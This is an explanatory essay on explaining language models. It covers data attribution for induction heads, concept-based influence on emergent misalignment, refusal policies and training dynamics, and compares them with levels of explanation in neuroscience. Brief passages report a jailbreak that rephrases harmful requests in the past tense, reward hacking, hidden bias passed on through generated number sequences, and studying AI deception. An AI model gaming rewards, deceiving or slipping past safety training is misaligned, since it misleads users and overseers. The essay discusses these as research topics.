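In the invented model above, the weight $a$ is the mean of the training values 2 and 4, which minimizes the average of $\frac{1}{2}(a - z)^2$. The Hessian of this average is 1. At $a = 3$ the gradient for the value 4 is $3 - 4 = -1$, so $a$ rises by 1 per unit of $\epsilon$. Each value makes up half of the average, so removing the 4 means setting $\epsilon = -\frac{1}{2}$, which gives an estimated fall in $a$ of 0.5. The actual fall is 1, from 3 to 2. The estimate is wrong because the formula is accurate for small changes, and removing one of only two values is a large change. With 1,000 values, the estimate would be off by about 0.1%.

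According to Barez and colleagues, the original formula performs poorly on neural networks, including language models, because training seldom stops exactly at a minimum and $H$ often has no usable inverse. Newer versions have the more modest goal of finding weights that would accommodate the extra emphasis on $z$ while staying close to the existing weights and predictions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that the estimates can be brittle and describes an alternative in which the model's architecture supplies the attribution directly. A high influence score is best treated as a prediction that still needs testing.

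### From a test example to an attention head

To apply the formula to a single component, Chen and colleagues changed two parts of it. In place of the loss on a test example they put a function $f_{\text{probe}}$ that measures how well one component does its job, and they restricted the calculation to that component's own weights, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{MDA}}(z, \mathcal{D}_{\text{probe}}) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} \mathcal{L}(z)^\top\, \hat{H}^{-1}_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}(\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\text{probe}})$$

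As before, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on the training example $z$, and $\theta$ is all the model's weights. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{probe}}$ is a set of sequences used to measure the component. Both gradients are taken only with respect to the weights in $\theta_{\text{sub}}$, and $\hat{H}^{-1}_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}$ is an approximate inverse of the Hessian for those weights. Because $f_{\text{probe}}$ measures success rather than error, a positive score means that the example strengthens the component.

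For an induction head, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ contains the head's query, key, value and output weights. The probe sequences are repeated blocks of random tokens, like those used for the induction score. $f_{\text{probe}}$ adds up how much the head itself raises the score of the correct next token at each repetition. For a previous-token head, Chen and colleagues used only the query and key weights and measured how much the head attends to the preceding token.

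Defining $f_{\text{probe}}$ requires the component explanation, because one has to know what an induction head does. The details of that explanation also matter. When Chen and colleagues used a cruder probe that checked where the head attends but not what it copies, the training examples it picked out had less effect on the head.

### Deleting and repeating the data

They trained four small models from the Pythia family, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights, following the published recipe but saving checkpoints much more often. In each model they located the window in which an induction head forms, from when its induction score rises above the noise (about 0.1) until it reaches 0.4 to 0.5. For the smallest model, the window ran from step 1,000 to step 1,999 and included about a million samples of text. They computed an influence score for every sample in the window. Then they trained again,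 either ignoring the top-scoring samples, about a tenth of the total, or inserting extra copies of them. As controls, they ignored or repeated an equal number of random samples.

Ignoring the top-scoring samples delayed or weakened the head, and repeating them made it form sooner. The random samples made almost no difference. The same pattern appeared with previous-token heads. To test whether any repetitive text would work, the induction-head experiments also included a control set that matched the chosen samples in repeated phrases, unpredictability and type of text. The samples chosen by influence still had the largest effect.

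Many of these samples look like rubbish. They include XML files with long blocks of encoded data, LaTeX source, program code, database rows, and a string that repeats "Aczg". The copying that induction heads do helps a model predict such text. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from the 14-million-weight model's top 2,000 samples and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this synthetic text strengthened the induction head in all four models. In the largest, the score at the end of the window rose from 0.508 to 0.558, whereas text based on that model's own top samples raised it only to 0.521.

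The heads nevertheless ended up about equally strong, whatever the researchers had deleted or repeated. Influential samples turned up evenly throughout training, not in a burst just before the head appeared. The induction score still rose noticeably even when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the samples in the window. The repetitive documents therefore affect how fast the head forms, but the training data as a whole is enough to produce it. This contradicts the simplest joint account, in which a model trained without those documents would have no induction head. Someone with only the ranked list of documents could easily have believed that deleting them would prevent the head from forming. Correcting that belief required measuring the head at many checkpoints.

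In-context learning changed along with the heads. Chen and colleagues measured it by subtracting the average loss on the first 50 tokens of a text from the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the model gains from a longer context. Samples that sped up the formation of the induction head improved this measure, and deleting them made it worse. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But they intervened on the data, and repetitive text might also improve in-context learning in some other way. They concede that hidden confounders are possible.

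An older experiment, from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, partly makes up for this weakness because it changed the architecture. The change built the previous-token head's function into the attention calculation, so the circuit could form within one layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting a head from a finished model could not have shown this, because deletion reveals only that the model depends on the head now.

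The method has two limits that matter for using it on commercial systems. First, the score covers only a sample's direct effect on the head and omits effects that arrive through other parts, such as a previous-token head that the induction head relies on. This omission may matter more as models grow. In the 160-million-weight model, an intervention weakened some induction heads while others became stronger, as if to compensate. Second, the retraining stopped at 160 million weights. For models with 1 and 7 billion weights, Chen and colleagues computed the scores and read the top samples, which included lists of similar search phrases, tables of monthly figures and fragments of web-page code. These samples look plausible, but nobody has retrained a model of that size to test whether they have any effect.

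### Starting from a concept instead of a circuit

Mechanistic data attribution needs a well-understood component to start from, and nobody has one for flattery, harmful advice or most other behaviours that worry overseers. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces that component with a direction in the model's activations, for example one along which activation increases when the model gives malicious answers. The method keeps the rest of the influence function, including all the weights normally used, and calculates how each training example changes the activation along that direction.

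They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They built four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights on them, and had another language model rate the results for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the top-ranked examples and training again lowered the rating more effectively than using ordinary influence functions did, on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20 per cent could produce a more malicious model than training on everything.

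A much faster method measures how strongly each training text activates the direction, taking 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,170. It did well when the training and test topics were similar but sometimes failed completely when they differed, as with a dataset of faulty mathematics. On a real-world collection of conversations, the faster method gave the best result. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and the "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5 per cent that the faster method ranked safest also raised the instruction score to 67, with an "evil" rating of 0.8.

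Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, went after a whole decision: when does the model refuse a request? They approximated the answer with a weighted sum of 75 internal features,

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where $X$ holds the features' activations on several thousand prompts, $Y$ holds the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't", $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the coefficients small and $I$ is the identity matrix. The coefficients $W$ are the model's approximate refusal policy. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the researchers took one training step and estimated how $W$ would change, either because the features responded differently or because the model became more or less inclined to refuse.

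Single training examples often had unintended effects. An example that taught the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog strengthened refusal for violent scenes, but it also strengthened refusal for questions about religious and ethnic groups and weakened it for requests about copyright permission. Human reviewers checked the examples that the method had flagged and removed those whose main effect was on the wrong feature. The retrained model handled 84.0 per cent of test prompts correctly, compared with 79.5 per cent after training on all 200 examples.

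That is weak evidence for the method. Before any fine-tuning, the model got 85.0 per cent right, though it refused far fewer harmful requests. The fitted policy predicts refusals with only 64 to 70 per cent accuracy, and on one of the three main sets of prompts it barely beats always guessing the more common answer. Habibi and colleagues did not test removing the same number of examples at random and did only one training run per condition, as they acknowledge.

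Both successors link data to something inside the model, but these links are less informative than those for induction heads. A developer can use a direction labelled "evil" to identify texts to remove, but this doesn't explain how the model uses the direction or why training produced it.

### The case for studying training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, want the whole field to study how models are trained. They regard a trained model as a snapshot of a process, and think most interpretability research explains the snapshot while neglecting the process. Explaining why a model did something on a particular input is useful for a company that needs to assure customers or comply with rules, but they think the scientific question is why the model developed the behaviour.

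They complain that developers patch behaviour without understanding it. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 responded to "CEO" mostly with white men, the company quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more diverse but did not change the model's bias. Fine-tuning for safety is often similarly shallow. For example, people have bypassed it by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

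To judge whether the field is getting anywhere, they propose three abilities, each more demanding than the one before.

1. **Predict.** Researchers can forecast a property of the model before training ends, and preferably before it begins. They can already do this for the overall loss, using scaling laws.
2. **Intervene.** They can recognise that a training run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirect it. In one experiment, researchers changed when a language model developed internal structures for syntax, and so confirmed that these lead to a later jump in its grammar.
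3. **Design.** They can choose a property in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces it. Nobody can yet do this even for a simple target. If developers want an image generator to show women in some profession at the rate found in employment statistics, matching that rate in the training data is not enough.

Biderman and colleagues treat these abilities as signs of understanding rather than as the goal, since a fitted curve can predict a property without explaining it. The induction head work does well by this standard. Chen and colleagues intervened successfully, and their synthetic text is a first step towards design.

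Biderman and colleagues add that data attribution needs more care than it usually gets, because the question changes with what the researcher holds fixed. Later examples tend to influence a model more, so one method may estimate an example's average contribution when the data is reshuffled and the model retrained, while another estimates its contribution to this particular model, given the order of its training data. Suppose a simpler training program starts the invented model at $a = 0$ and moves $a$ halfway towards each value in turn.

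| | Order 2, 4 | Order 4, 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value of $a$ | 2.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Change if the 2 is missing | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Change if the 4 is missing | −1.5 | −1 | −1.25 |

If training used the order 4, 2, the value 2 had no effect on the finished model, although it matters on average. An investigator tracing the source of this model's fault needs the column for the order that occurred, while a developer choosing data for the next model needs the average. Biderman and colleagues find that researchers often confuse the two.

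### Do the weights make the history redundant?

There is a short argument against all this effort. Let $x$ be the input and $r$ the random numbers that the software uses to choose among likely tokens. The output of a model with weights $\theta$ is then

$$y = f_\theta(x, r)$$

and its training history appears nowhere in the equation. The history affects the output only through the weights, so for someone who has the weights it changes no probability:

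$$P(y \mid \theta, x, \text{history}) = P(y \mid \theta, x)$$

Two models with identical weights would behave identically on every prompt, even if two companies had trained them differently. An overseer has to decide about the model itself, and its weights determine what it will do. How training produced those weights is a separate question, much as the biologists Ernst Mayr and Niko Tinbergen separated how a trait works from how it evolved.

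The argument is correct as far as it goes, but even though the weights determine a model's behaviour, it may be impossible in practice to work that behaviour out from them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and no inspector can try them all. An inspector also needs access to the weights. A regulator who is only allowed to send prompts to a company's model can evaluate $f_\theta$ only one prompt at a time, but if she has good records of the model's training, she may learn a good deal from them.

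### History as a guide to where to look

Training history can save an inspector a lot of work, even if everything it reveals could in principle be learned from the finished model. Someone can find the prime factors of 8,051 without help, but a hint to try 83 saves them work. They can check the hint by dividing, which gives 97, regardless of where it came from. Similarly, an inspector can use the training history to form a hypothesis and then test it on the finished model.

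Developmental interpretability has supplied leads of this sort. Its main tool is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$ (unrelated to the penalty above). It describes the region of weight settings near the trained ones where the loss is within $\delta$ of the minimum. As $\delta$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to $\delta^\lambda$. For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, $\lambda$ is $\frac{1}{2}$, and for the flatter $w^4$ it is $\frac{1}{4}$. A low value therefore means many nearby settings do about equally well, which researchers interpret as a simpler model.

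Barez and colleagues describe a study that tracked versions of this coefficient for each attention head of a two-layer transformer. The coefficients followed similar curves for heads of the same type, and the curves led the researchers to a previously undescribed circuit that handles common sequences of tokens even when other tokens interrupt them. An induction score could not have found this circuit, because researchers have to know what a head does before they can write a score for it. Calculating the coefficients takes a lot of computation, and so far people have done it only on toy models.

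Another case concerns neurons that respond to only one class of input, which for a while seemed a promising way to understand networks. Researchers then discovered that these neurons made the networks perform worse, and later work explained that they were left over from early training. Biderman and colleagues fairly take this as a warning against neglecting how a model was trained. But the finding that mattered to anyone relying on these neurons came from studying their effect on performance, before their origin was known. An inspector could have rejected them as a guide to the model without knowing its training history.

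A better example is comparing a trained model with its own random starting point. Sparse autoencoders and maps of important input features can both produce plausible explanations of a network that has not yet learned anything. When a method does this, its plausible explanations of the trained network are poor evidence of what the network learned. An inspector can discover that her method is unreliable by testing it on an early checkpoint, but not by studying the equation for $y$, even though the equation remains true.

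### Models that don't exist yet

The redundancy argument assumes that the weights are fixed, but developers fine-tune models, release updates and train successors. An overseer who correctly explained one set of weights could therefore be wrong about a later set. Barez and colleagues give several examples. The heads that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same. Some induction heads later turn into function-vector heads. In experiments with synthetic data, in-context learning appeared and then faded while the training loss was still falling.

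Studies of training can show what tends to persist in a model. Individual neurons tend not to, so Biderman and colleagues think a claim about neuron 347 in layer 8 is at the wrong level of description for a general theory. High-level mechanisms are often more stable, though they also vary in some settings.

Actual forecasts are still rare. Scaling laws predict the overall loss well, but a smooth loss curve can hide an abrupt change in one ability. In grokking, the best-understood case, a small network learns its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly succeeds. Researchers identified the circuit responsible by analysing the finished network, then went back through the checkpoints and found that it had been growing steadily all along. A monitor tracking this circuit would have given advance warning, but nobody could have built one before analysing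 the finished network.

Barez and colleagues say that in most early-warning results, too, researchers recognised the signal only afterwards. Nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. Researchers have forecast some narrower properties in advance. By fine-tuning small models, one group could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Another group used measurements from training to predict reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well that its users would not want. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, their predictor ranked the two correctly 82 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which runs to examine more closely, but too unreliable to replace inspecting the result.

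### Repair

A developer who finds a fault can change the weights directly, add a filter, or fine-tune the model until the fault no longer shows, all without knowing where the fault came from. Changing the training data does require that knowledge, and Kowal and colleagues have shown that it can work. They removed the examples that their method identified as responsible, trained again, and got a less malicious model. Their results also show that a repair may need little training history, because the method that takes less compute uses only how each text activates a direction in the model before fine-tuning, with no record of the training run.

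In the induction head experiments, deleting the most influential tenth of the samples delayed the head without preventing it. A developer trying to remove a component that repeats passwords might likewise delete the most influential documents, see the fault disappear at the next checkpoint, and release a model in which it later comes back. If she knew how the score develops over time, she would know to wait and measure again.

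Removing data can also have side effects. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of what remained about others. So a repair based on the training history still has to be tested on the new weights. The redundancy argument then applies again, because only the new weights determine whether the fault has gone.

### Which decisions depend on the history?

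If a company's assistant has repeated a user's password, the company already knows enough to restrict or withdraw the assistant. Learning which training documents shaped the attention head responsible, and at which checkpoints it formed, would not change the case for acting, and waiting for an integrated explanation would leave more users exposed. The redundancy argument is therefore right for decisions about one fixed model with a demonstrated fault.

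Inspecting a model's current weights does not help with decisions about weights that do not yet exist, such as whether to let a training run continue, whether last month's inspection still covers this month's update, or which data to leave out of the next model. Biderman and colleagues are right that these decisions require knowledge of training, but that knowledge is still too limited to settle most of them on its own. No published system monitors a large training run, intervenes when something goes wrong and checks that the intervention worked. Until one does, an overseer has good reason to inspect every new version as well as its training.

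If an inspector has a week to examine a model, a list of suspicious training documents or of attention heads that changed abruptly during training can help her decide where to look first. Without such a list, she can search the finished model by other means.

Approving a model in which nobody has found a fault is harder, whether a reviewer has its weights or its training record. The weights determine whether the model has a fault, but the reviewer cannot tell by reading them. A record of carefully filtered training data makes some faults less likely but cannot rule out all of them. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a model picked up another model's hidden bias by training only on number sequences that the other model had generated.

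## How has neuroscience joined explanations at different levels?

Neuroscientists have had to connect different kinds of explanation for much longer than AI researchers have. To explain memory, one neuroscientist may study the chemistry of a single cell and another may study how a rat finds its way through a maze. Philosophers disagree about how such findings should fit together and how often they do.

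### Explaining each science by the one below

*Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, a 1958 paper by the philosophers Oppenheim and Putnam, describes what it would take for all of science to become one theory. It sorts the world into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Everything above the lowest level consists of parts from the level below. Oppenheim and Putnam hoped that scientists could explain each level by the next one down, which they called micro-reduction.

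A theory of the parts, $T_1$, reduces a theory of the wholes, $T_2$, if it meets three conditions:

1. $T_2$ uses some terms that $T_1$ does not.
2. $T_1$ explains every observation that $T_2$ explains.
3. $T_1$ is at least as well systematised as $T_2$. It may be more complicated, but then it has to explain enough extra to make up for that.

This is a weaker requirement than the one Nagel set three years later, because the laws of $T_2$ don't have to follow from $T_1$ as long as scientists could use $T_1$ in place of $T_2$. Reductions can also be chained. If neurons explain psychology, chemistry explains neurons and atomic physics explains chemistry, then physics explains psychology in principle, even though nobody could work out what a person will do directly from her particles. Oppenheim and Putnam thought this goal credible enough to work towards, though they did not claim to have shown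 that science can reach it.

A language model seems ideal for this treatment, with behaviour at the top, circuits and attention heads in between, and weights at the bottom. But the weights alone do not reduce theories of the model's behaviour, even though running the model reproduces every output. They fail the third condition because billions of separate numbers are hardly a system.

Oppenheim and Putnam also ruled out circular explanations. For example, someone could call an atom "Tran" if it belongs to a transparent substance, and then explain why water is transparent by saying that its atoms are Tran. Researchers come close to this if they label a direction in a model's activations "deception" because it is active when the model deceives, and then cite the direction to explain the deception. They need an independent description of the direction, such as how the model computes it or what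 changes when they remove it.

Micro-reduction does not help combine component and data explanations. Oppenheim and Putnam doubted that one science could reduce another unless both study the same things or one studies parts of what the other studies. Training documents are not parts of an attention head, so even a perfect reduction of a model's behaviour to its weights would leave the data explanation unchanged.

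### What each of Marr's levels leaves open

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a different kind of level. His levels are three questions about the same system, and nothing on one level is part of anything on another. In arguing that interpretability researchers should adopt Marr's scheme, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain it with the example of a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds up prices. At the algorithmic level, it represents the prices in some notation, perhaps decimal, and follows a procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it does this with gears or silicon.

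Marr thought that none of these descriptions could replace the others. Many procedures give the same total, so knowing that the register adds doesn't reveal which one it uses. Knowing the procedure doesn't reveal what the machine is made of. And someone could inspect every gear without learning why a shop needs addition rather than, say, multiplication. Marr explained this using the rules of shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order in which goods reach the till should not matter, and paying for goods in two piles should cost the same as paying for them in one. He similarly thought that the study of bird flight should begin with aerodynamics rather than feathers.

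The levels still restrict one another. Knowing a system's task narrows the search for its algorithm, and knowing its hardware rules out algorithms that the hardware couldn't run. Induction heads are an example of both. They work on repeated nonsense, so their algorithm can't be based on which words usually go together. The hardware matters too, because an ordinary transformer with only one layer can't run the two-step algorithm.

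Marr's questions, however, concern a system that already exists. A researcher could answer all three for an induction head without learning anything about the documents or the training run that produced it.

### Constraints on one mechanism

The philosopher Carl Craver rejects reduction as a description of how neuroscientists combine their work. In *Beyond reduction*, he argues that different fields integrate their research by adding constraints on a shared description of one mechanism. A mechanism, in his sense, is a set of parts whose organised activities regularly produce some result. A mechanism has levels because its parts may also be mechanisms, with smaller parts of their own. Unlike Oppenheim and Putnam's six levels, which apply to the whole world, these levels vary in number and content with the mechanism under study.

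Miłkowski (2016), in *Integrating cognitive (neuro)science using mechanisms*, quotes Craver's definition of a constraint. It is a finding that either changes the boundaries of "the space of plausible mechanisms" or makes some of them more probable than others. Bayes' rule is one way to write this down. For a possible mechanism $M$ and a finding $c$,

$$P(M \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(c)}$$

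If a finding $c$ is impossible under a proposed mechanism $M$, then $P(c \mid M) = 0$ and $M$ is ruled out. If $c$ is only unlikely under $M$, then $M$ becomes less probable. Researchers in any field can supply such a finding without translating their theory into another field's terms. An anatomist may show that two parts don't touch, a physiologist that a process is too slow, and a psychologist that the animal can do something the proposed mechanism couldn't.

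Craver calls the result a mosaic. His position is close to Mitchell's integrative pluralism, and it is the closest that the philosophy of neuroscience comes to the kind of integration interpretability researchers would need. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds a tension in it. Craver values mechanisms because they really control the outcome, but he also lets researchers stop at a higher level when that is more useful, even if the causes are at a lower level. This objection matters more to metaphysics than to oversight, because a developer who can correct a model by changing one attention head has found something that controls the outcome, whatever the individual weights are doing.

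Two explanations can agree without being integrated. Miłkowski's example involves mirror neurons, which fire in macaques both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. In 2006, researchers scanned people's brains while showing them sexual images. A region associated with mirror neurons responded more to the sex that the viewer preferred, and the researchers proposed this response as a marker of sexual orientation. Miłkowski objects that such neurons also respond to other observed actions, so they cannot explain a preference. The two theories can both be true, but neither constrains the other. Merely listing an influential document beside an important attention head does not integrate the two explanations either, for the same reason.

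### How a curiosity became part of memory

Craver's main example is long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. When an electrical pulse reaches the end of the sending cell, the cell releases a chemical that changes the voltage of the receiving cell. After a burst of rapid pulses, a single test pulse can produce a larger response than before, and the effect may last for hours, days or weeks.

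Researchers study LTP mostly in the hippocampus, a brain structure they linked to memory partly by studying a patient known as H.M. In the 1950s a surgeon removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could not remember new facts or events, although his memory for skills was relatively unimpaired. Miłkowski notes that the operation also removed neighbouring tissue, so the case did not settle what the hippocampus does.

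Craver (2003), in *The Making of a Memory Mechanism*, found that long-term potentiation (LTP) did not result from a search for the mechanism of memory, although textbooks tend to present it that way. Physiologists in the 1950s used the strengthening of hippocampal synapses as a laboratory tool. They worked on the hippocampus because of its role in epilepsy and because its simple layout made it a convenient model of the cortex. Terje Lømo reported the lasting form of this strengthening in Oslo in 1966. Tim Bliss, who was looking for a physical basis of memory, joined him later, and in 1973 they published a detailed account based on experiments with rabbits.

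Bliss and Lømo drew on what psychologists knew about memory to decide what to look for. Other known forms of synaptic strengthening wore off within minutes, too soon to explain long-lasting memory. They therefore cared a great deal about how long the response lasted, and sat up at night with growing excitement as it stayed high for hours.

They also had to find out what had changed. The receiving cells might have become more excitable in general, the test pulse might have been affecting the sending cells differently, or the synapses might have become more effective. Their measurements ruled out everything except the synapses. There were still four possible reasons for that change, including that the sending cell was releasing more of the chemical or that the receiving cell had become more sensitive to it. They had no evidence to decide between the four.

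The effect was also erratic. All three of their measures increased in only 29 per cent of the experiments, and the results got worse when the work moved from Norway to London. Bliss admitted in a conference paper that he had "no evidence one way or the other" on whether LTP was connected with memory. Craver thinks the papers of 1973 mattered because they treated LTP as one component of a memory mechanism. That left later researchers to find out what produces LTP and what it contributes to memory.

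Research on molecules helped explain what produces LTP. When experimenters held the receiving cell's voltage steady during the burst of pulses, no LTP followed, so activity in the sending cell alone is not enough. One explanation is the NMDA receptor, a protein in the receiving cell. The sending cell releases a chemical, glutamate, that opens a pore in the receptor, but magnesium ions block the pore until the receiving cell's voltage rises. Calcium can then enter and start the reactions that strengthen the synapse. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that memories form when both cells are active together, and the NMDA receptor lets calcium in only under that condition.

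*Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver, 2002) describes a spatial memory mechanism with roughly four levels.

| Level | What happens there | How researchers study it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole animal | A mouse learns where a platform lies hidden in a pool | Mazes and other tests of behaviour |
| Hippocampus | Cells that fire at particular places form a map | Recordings from many cells at once |
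| Synapse | LTP strengthens connections | Electrical stimulation and recording |
| Molecules | NMDA receptors let calcium in | Biochemistry and genetics |

Researchers connected the levels by changing something at one and measuring the effect at another. Some put a rat in a maze, recorded from its hippocampus, and found that certain cells fired only when the rat was in certain places. Others later predicted the rat's path from such recordings. But the firing might have been a by-product of something that also caused the navigation.

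In 1996 several groups reported deleting the gene for part of the NMDA receptor in one region of the mouse hippocampus. The affected synapses no longer showed long-term potentiation (LTP) under normal conditions. The cells' maps of space were blurred, and the mice swam at random while normal mice learned to go straight to the platform. Sharp maps without LTP would have counted against the idea that LTP helps to form them. However, deleting a gene may harm cells in other ways, and a damaged mouse may navigate badly for many reasons.

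Another group therefore tried to improve the mechanism in 1999 by altering adult mice to produce more of a receptor component typical of young animals. The receptors passed more current, LTP looked like that of young mice, and the animals learned faster and remembered for longer. Accidental damage is unlikely to explain this improvement. Craver concludes that the three types of experiment are best judged together, because they make up for each other's weaknesses.

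The resulting explanation connects four levels but is incomplete at every one. Craver calls it a sketch, with gaps at even the best-understood levels, and in 2002 neuroscientists still had no consensus on how LTP comes about.

Neuroscientists also disagreed about whether long-term potentiation (LTP) is a single phenomenon. Miłkowski cites a 2004 review that concluded its mechanisms vary between synapses. Researchers can either describe LTP more abstractly or split it into several phenomena, and no experiment determines which they should choose. Later, researchers found that a drug meant to block a protein called PKMζ disrupted established memories. Subsequent work cast doubt on the protein's role, until another group discovered a backup that takes over when PKMζ fails. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in their largest retrained model, where some induction heads became stronger as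 others weakened. In both cases, researchers who remove one part and find the behaviour intact may wrongly conclude that the part plays no role.

*LTP Revisited* argues more generally that changes in synaptic strength can explain more than the mosaic view captures, because Craver's assumptions about multilevel mechanisms limit that view.

### Can a model explain before anyone knows its parts?

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the nerve impulse, based on experiments with the giant nerve fibre of the squid. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and falls back again, as sodium and potassium ions cross the cell's membrane. Their equation for the total current is

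$$I = C_M \frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h (V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the currents carried by potassium, sodium, and all other ions combined. Each $G$ is the maximum conductance for those ions, a measure of how easily they can cross the membrane, and each bracket is the difference between the voltage and the value at which they would stop flowing. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ change with voltage and time, and determine how much of the maximum conductance is available. For example, if $m = 0.5$ and $h = 0.8$, then $m^3 h = 0.1$, and the sodium conductance is a tenth of its maximum.

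Hodgkin and Huxley used this to derive the shape, threshold and speed of the impulse, and the brief period afterwards when the cell is hard to excite again. They pictured three particles in the membrane that must move before sodium can pass, and a fourth that can block it, which would account for $m^3 h$. But they chose these expressions to fit their measurements, knew that others would have fitted just as well, and wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism".

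Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, agrees with Hodgkin and Huxley that their equations don't explain the nerve impulse. He compares the equations to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted where planets would appear without explaining why they move. Biologists could explain the impulse only after they found ion channels, proteins in the membrane that open and close to let particular ions through. The idea of channels was slow to gain acceptance. Between 1965 and 1973, eminent scientists at the Biophysical Society's meetings would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it implied nothing about mechanisms.

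Craver's verdict applies only to the equations without any interpretation. He accepts that Hodgkin and Huxley had a partial explanation when the equations are combined with what they already knew about ions crossing the membrane. He prefers explanations because they show how a system would behave under a wider range of changes, and the equations do reasonably well by that test. For instance, setting $G_{Na}$ to zero correctly predicts that a poison that stops the sodium current will prevent the impulse. But the equations don't show how such a poison works, or which other substances would do the same. It seems better to say that the equations explained something in 1952, and that the discovery of the channels explained a good deal more.

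The equations also constrained the search for channels, because any channel biologists proposed had to open and close at the speeds Hodgkin and Huxley had described. An accurate model of behaviour can therefore contribute to an integrated explanation before anyone knows what produces the behaviour. Scaling laws might do this for language models, since any theory of how circuits form has to be compatible with the smooth fall in loss they describe.

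### Patches instead of tiles

Stinson (2016), in *Mechanisms in psychology*, thinks that explanations of the mind and the brain overlap, leave loose ends and don't cover everything. They are more like patches on an old garment, in this view, than like the tiles of a mosaic, which meet at their edges.

Stinson compares two "filters". Early diagrams of the sodium channel showed a vague blob where there had to be a gate. Biologists then listed a dozen ways a gate might work, such as swinging, twisting or pinching shut, and eventually found that one of the channel's two gates works like a ball on a chain. Craver expects a sketch to develop this way. In 1958 the psychologist Donald Broadbent proposed that people can follow one voice among many because a filter in the mind blocks the rest. Anne Treisman changed the model in 1960 so that the filter only weakens the other voices, since people tend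 to notice their own names in them. Psychologists kept improving the model for decades, and used it in research on topics from reading to advertising, without looking for a physical filter. Stinson argues that the model already explained something, so psychologists were not waiting for neuroscientists to complete it.

Stinson's account of memory fits the mosaic less well. Psychologists divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval. Researchers searched the hippocampus for parts that perform each of these and mostly failed to find them. Recordings from rats instead revealed cells that map places, which nobody would have predicted from the psychological model. Stinson thinks the model held back the search, but she also thinks psychologists were right to keep it, because it still works for other purposes. Clinicians, for example, have used it to find ways to help patients remember what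 they learned in therapy, such as grouping information into meaningful chunks.

LTP may therefore be an unusually favourable case. Stinson also cites the philosopher Jacqueline Sullivan, who doubts that the mosaic is realistic because even experiments with nearly identical procedures produce results that are hard to fit together. Some philosophers who have studied the molecular biology of memory agree that real integration in neuroscience is still rare, despite the hopeful talk about it.

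The problem with categories in the memory example can also arise in interpretability. "Deception" and "flattery", like "retrieval", are names for behaviour, and a model need not have a part that corresponds to either. Someone who looks for a deception circuit and doesn't find one may have learned only that the model's parts divide the work differently.

Levy (2016), in *The unity of neuroscience*, thinks that Craver's mosaic has too little unity and that neuroscientists should aim for more if they can. He proposes a "flat" unity that does not depend on levels and is based on patterns that recur throughout the nervous system, including network motifs (small arrangements of connections), canonical computations (operations that the brain repeats in different places) and general principles of design. This resembles what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by unification, and induction heads are again the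 obvious example in AI. Levy's kind of unity would help an inspector apply what she learned from one model to the next, while Craver's would help her understand one behaviour of one model in depth.

### Marr's levels in a language model

He and colleagues apply Marr's scheme to deception by AI systems. At the computational level, they would ask what counts as deception, what purpose it serves in the model's overall behaviour, and which inputs lead to it. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, they would look for the layers and attention heads that do this, which might be in one place or spread throughout the model. They find that researchers have worked mostly on implementation and have neglected the computational level, which may be the most important. Vilas and colleagues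 independently recommend Marr's levels to the field in a position paper, also from 2024.

Sorting studies by level immediately makes their claims clearer. "This model can complete sentences grammatically", "it finds the subject and then matches the verb to it" and "these neurons encode whether the subject is plural" are claims at three different levels, and evidence for one does not establish the others. Integrating the studies also requires experiments that span levels, as the mouse experiments did. Causal abstraction is one way to do this, because it tests whether a proposed algorithm matches what happens in the activations.

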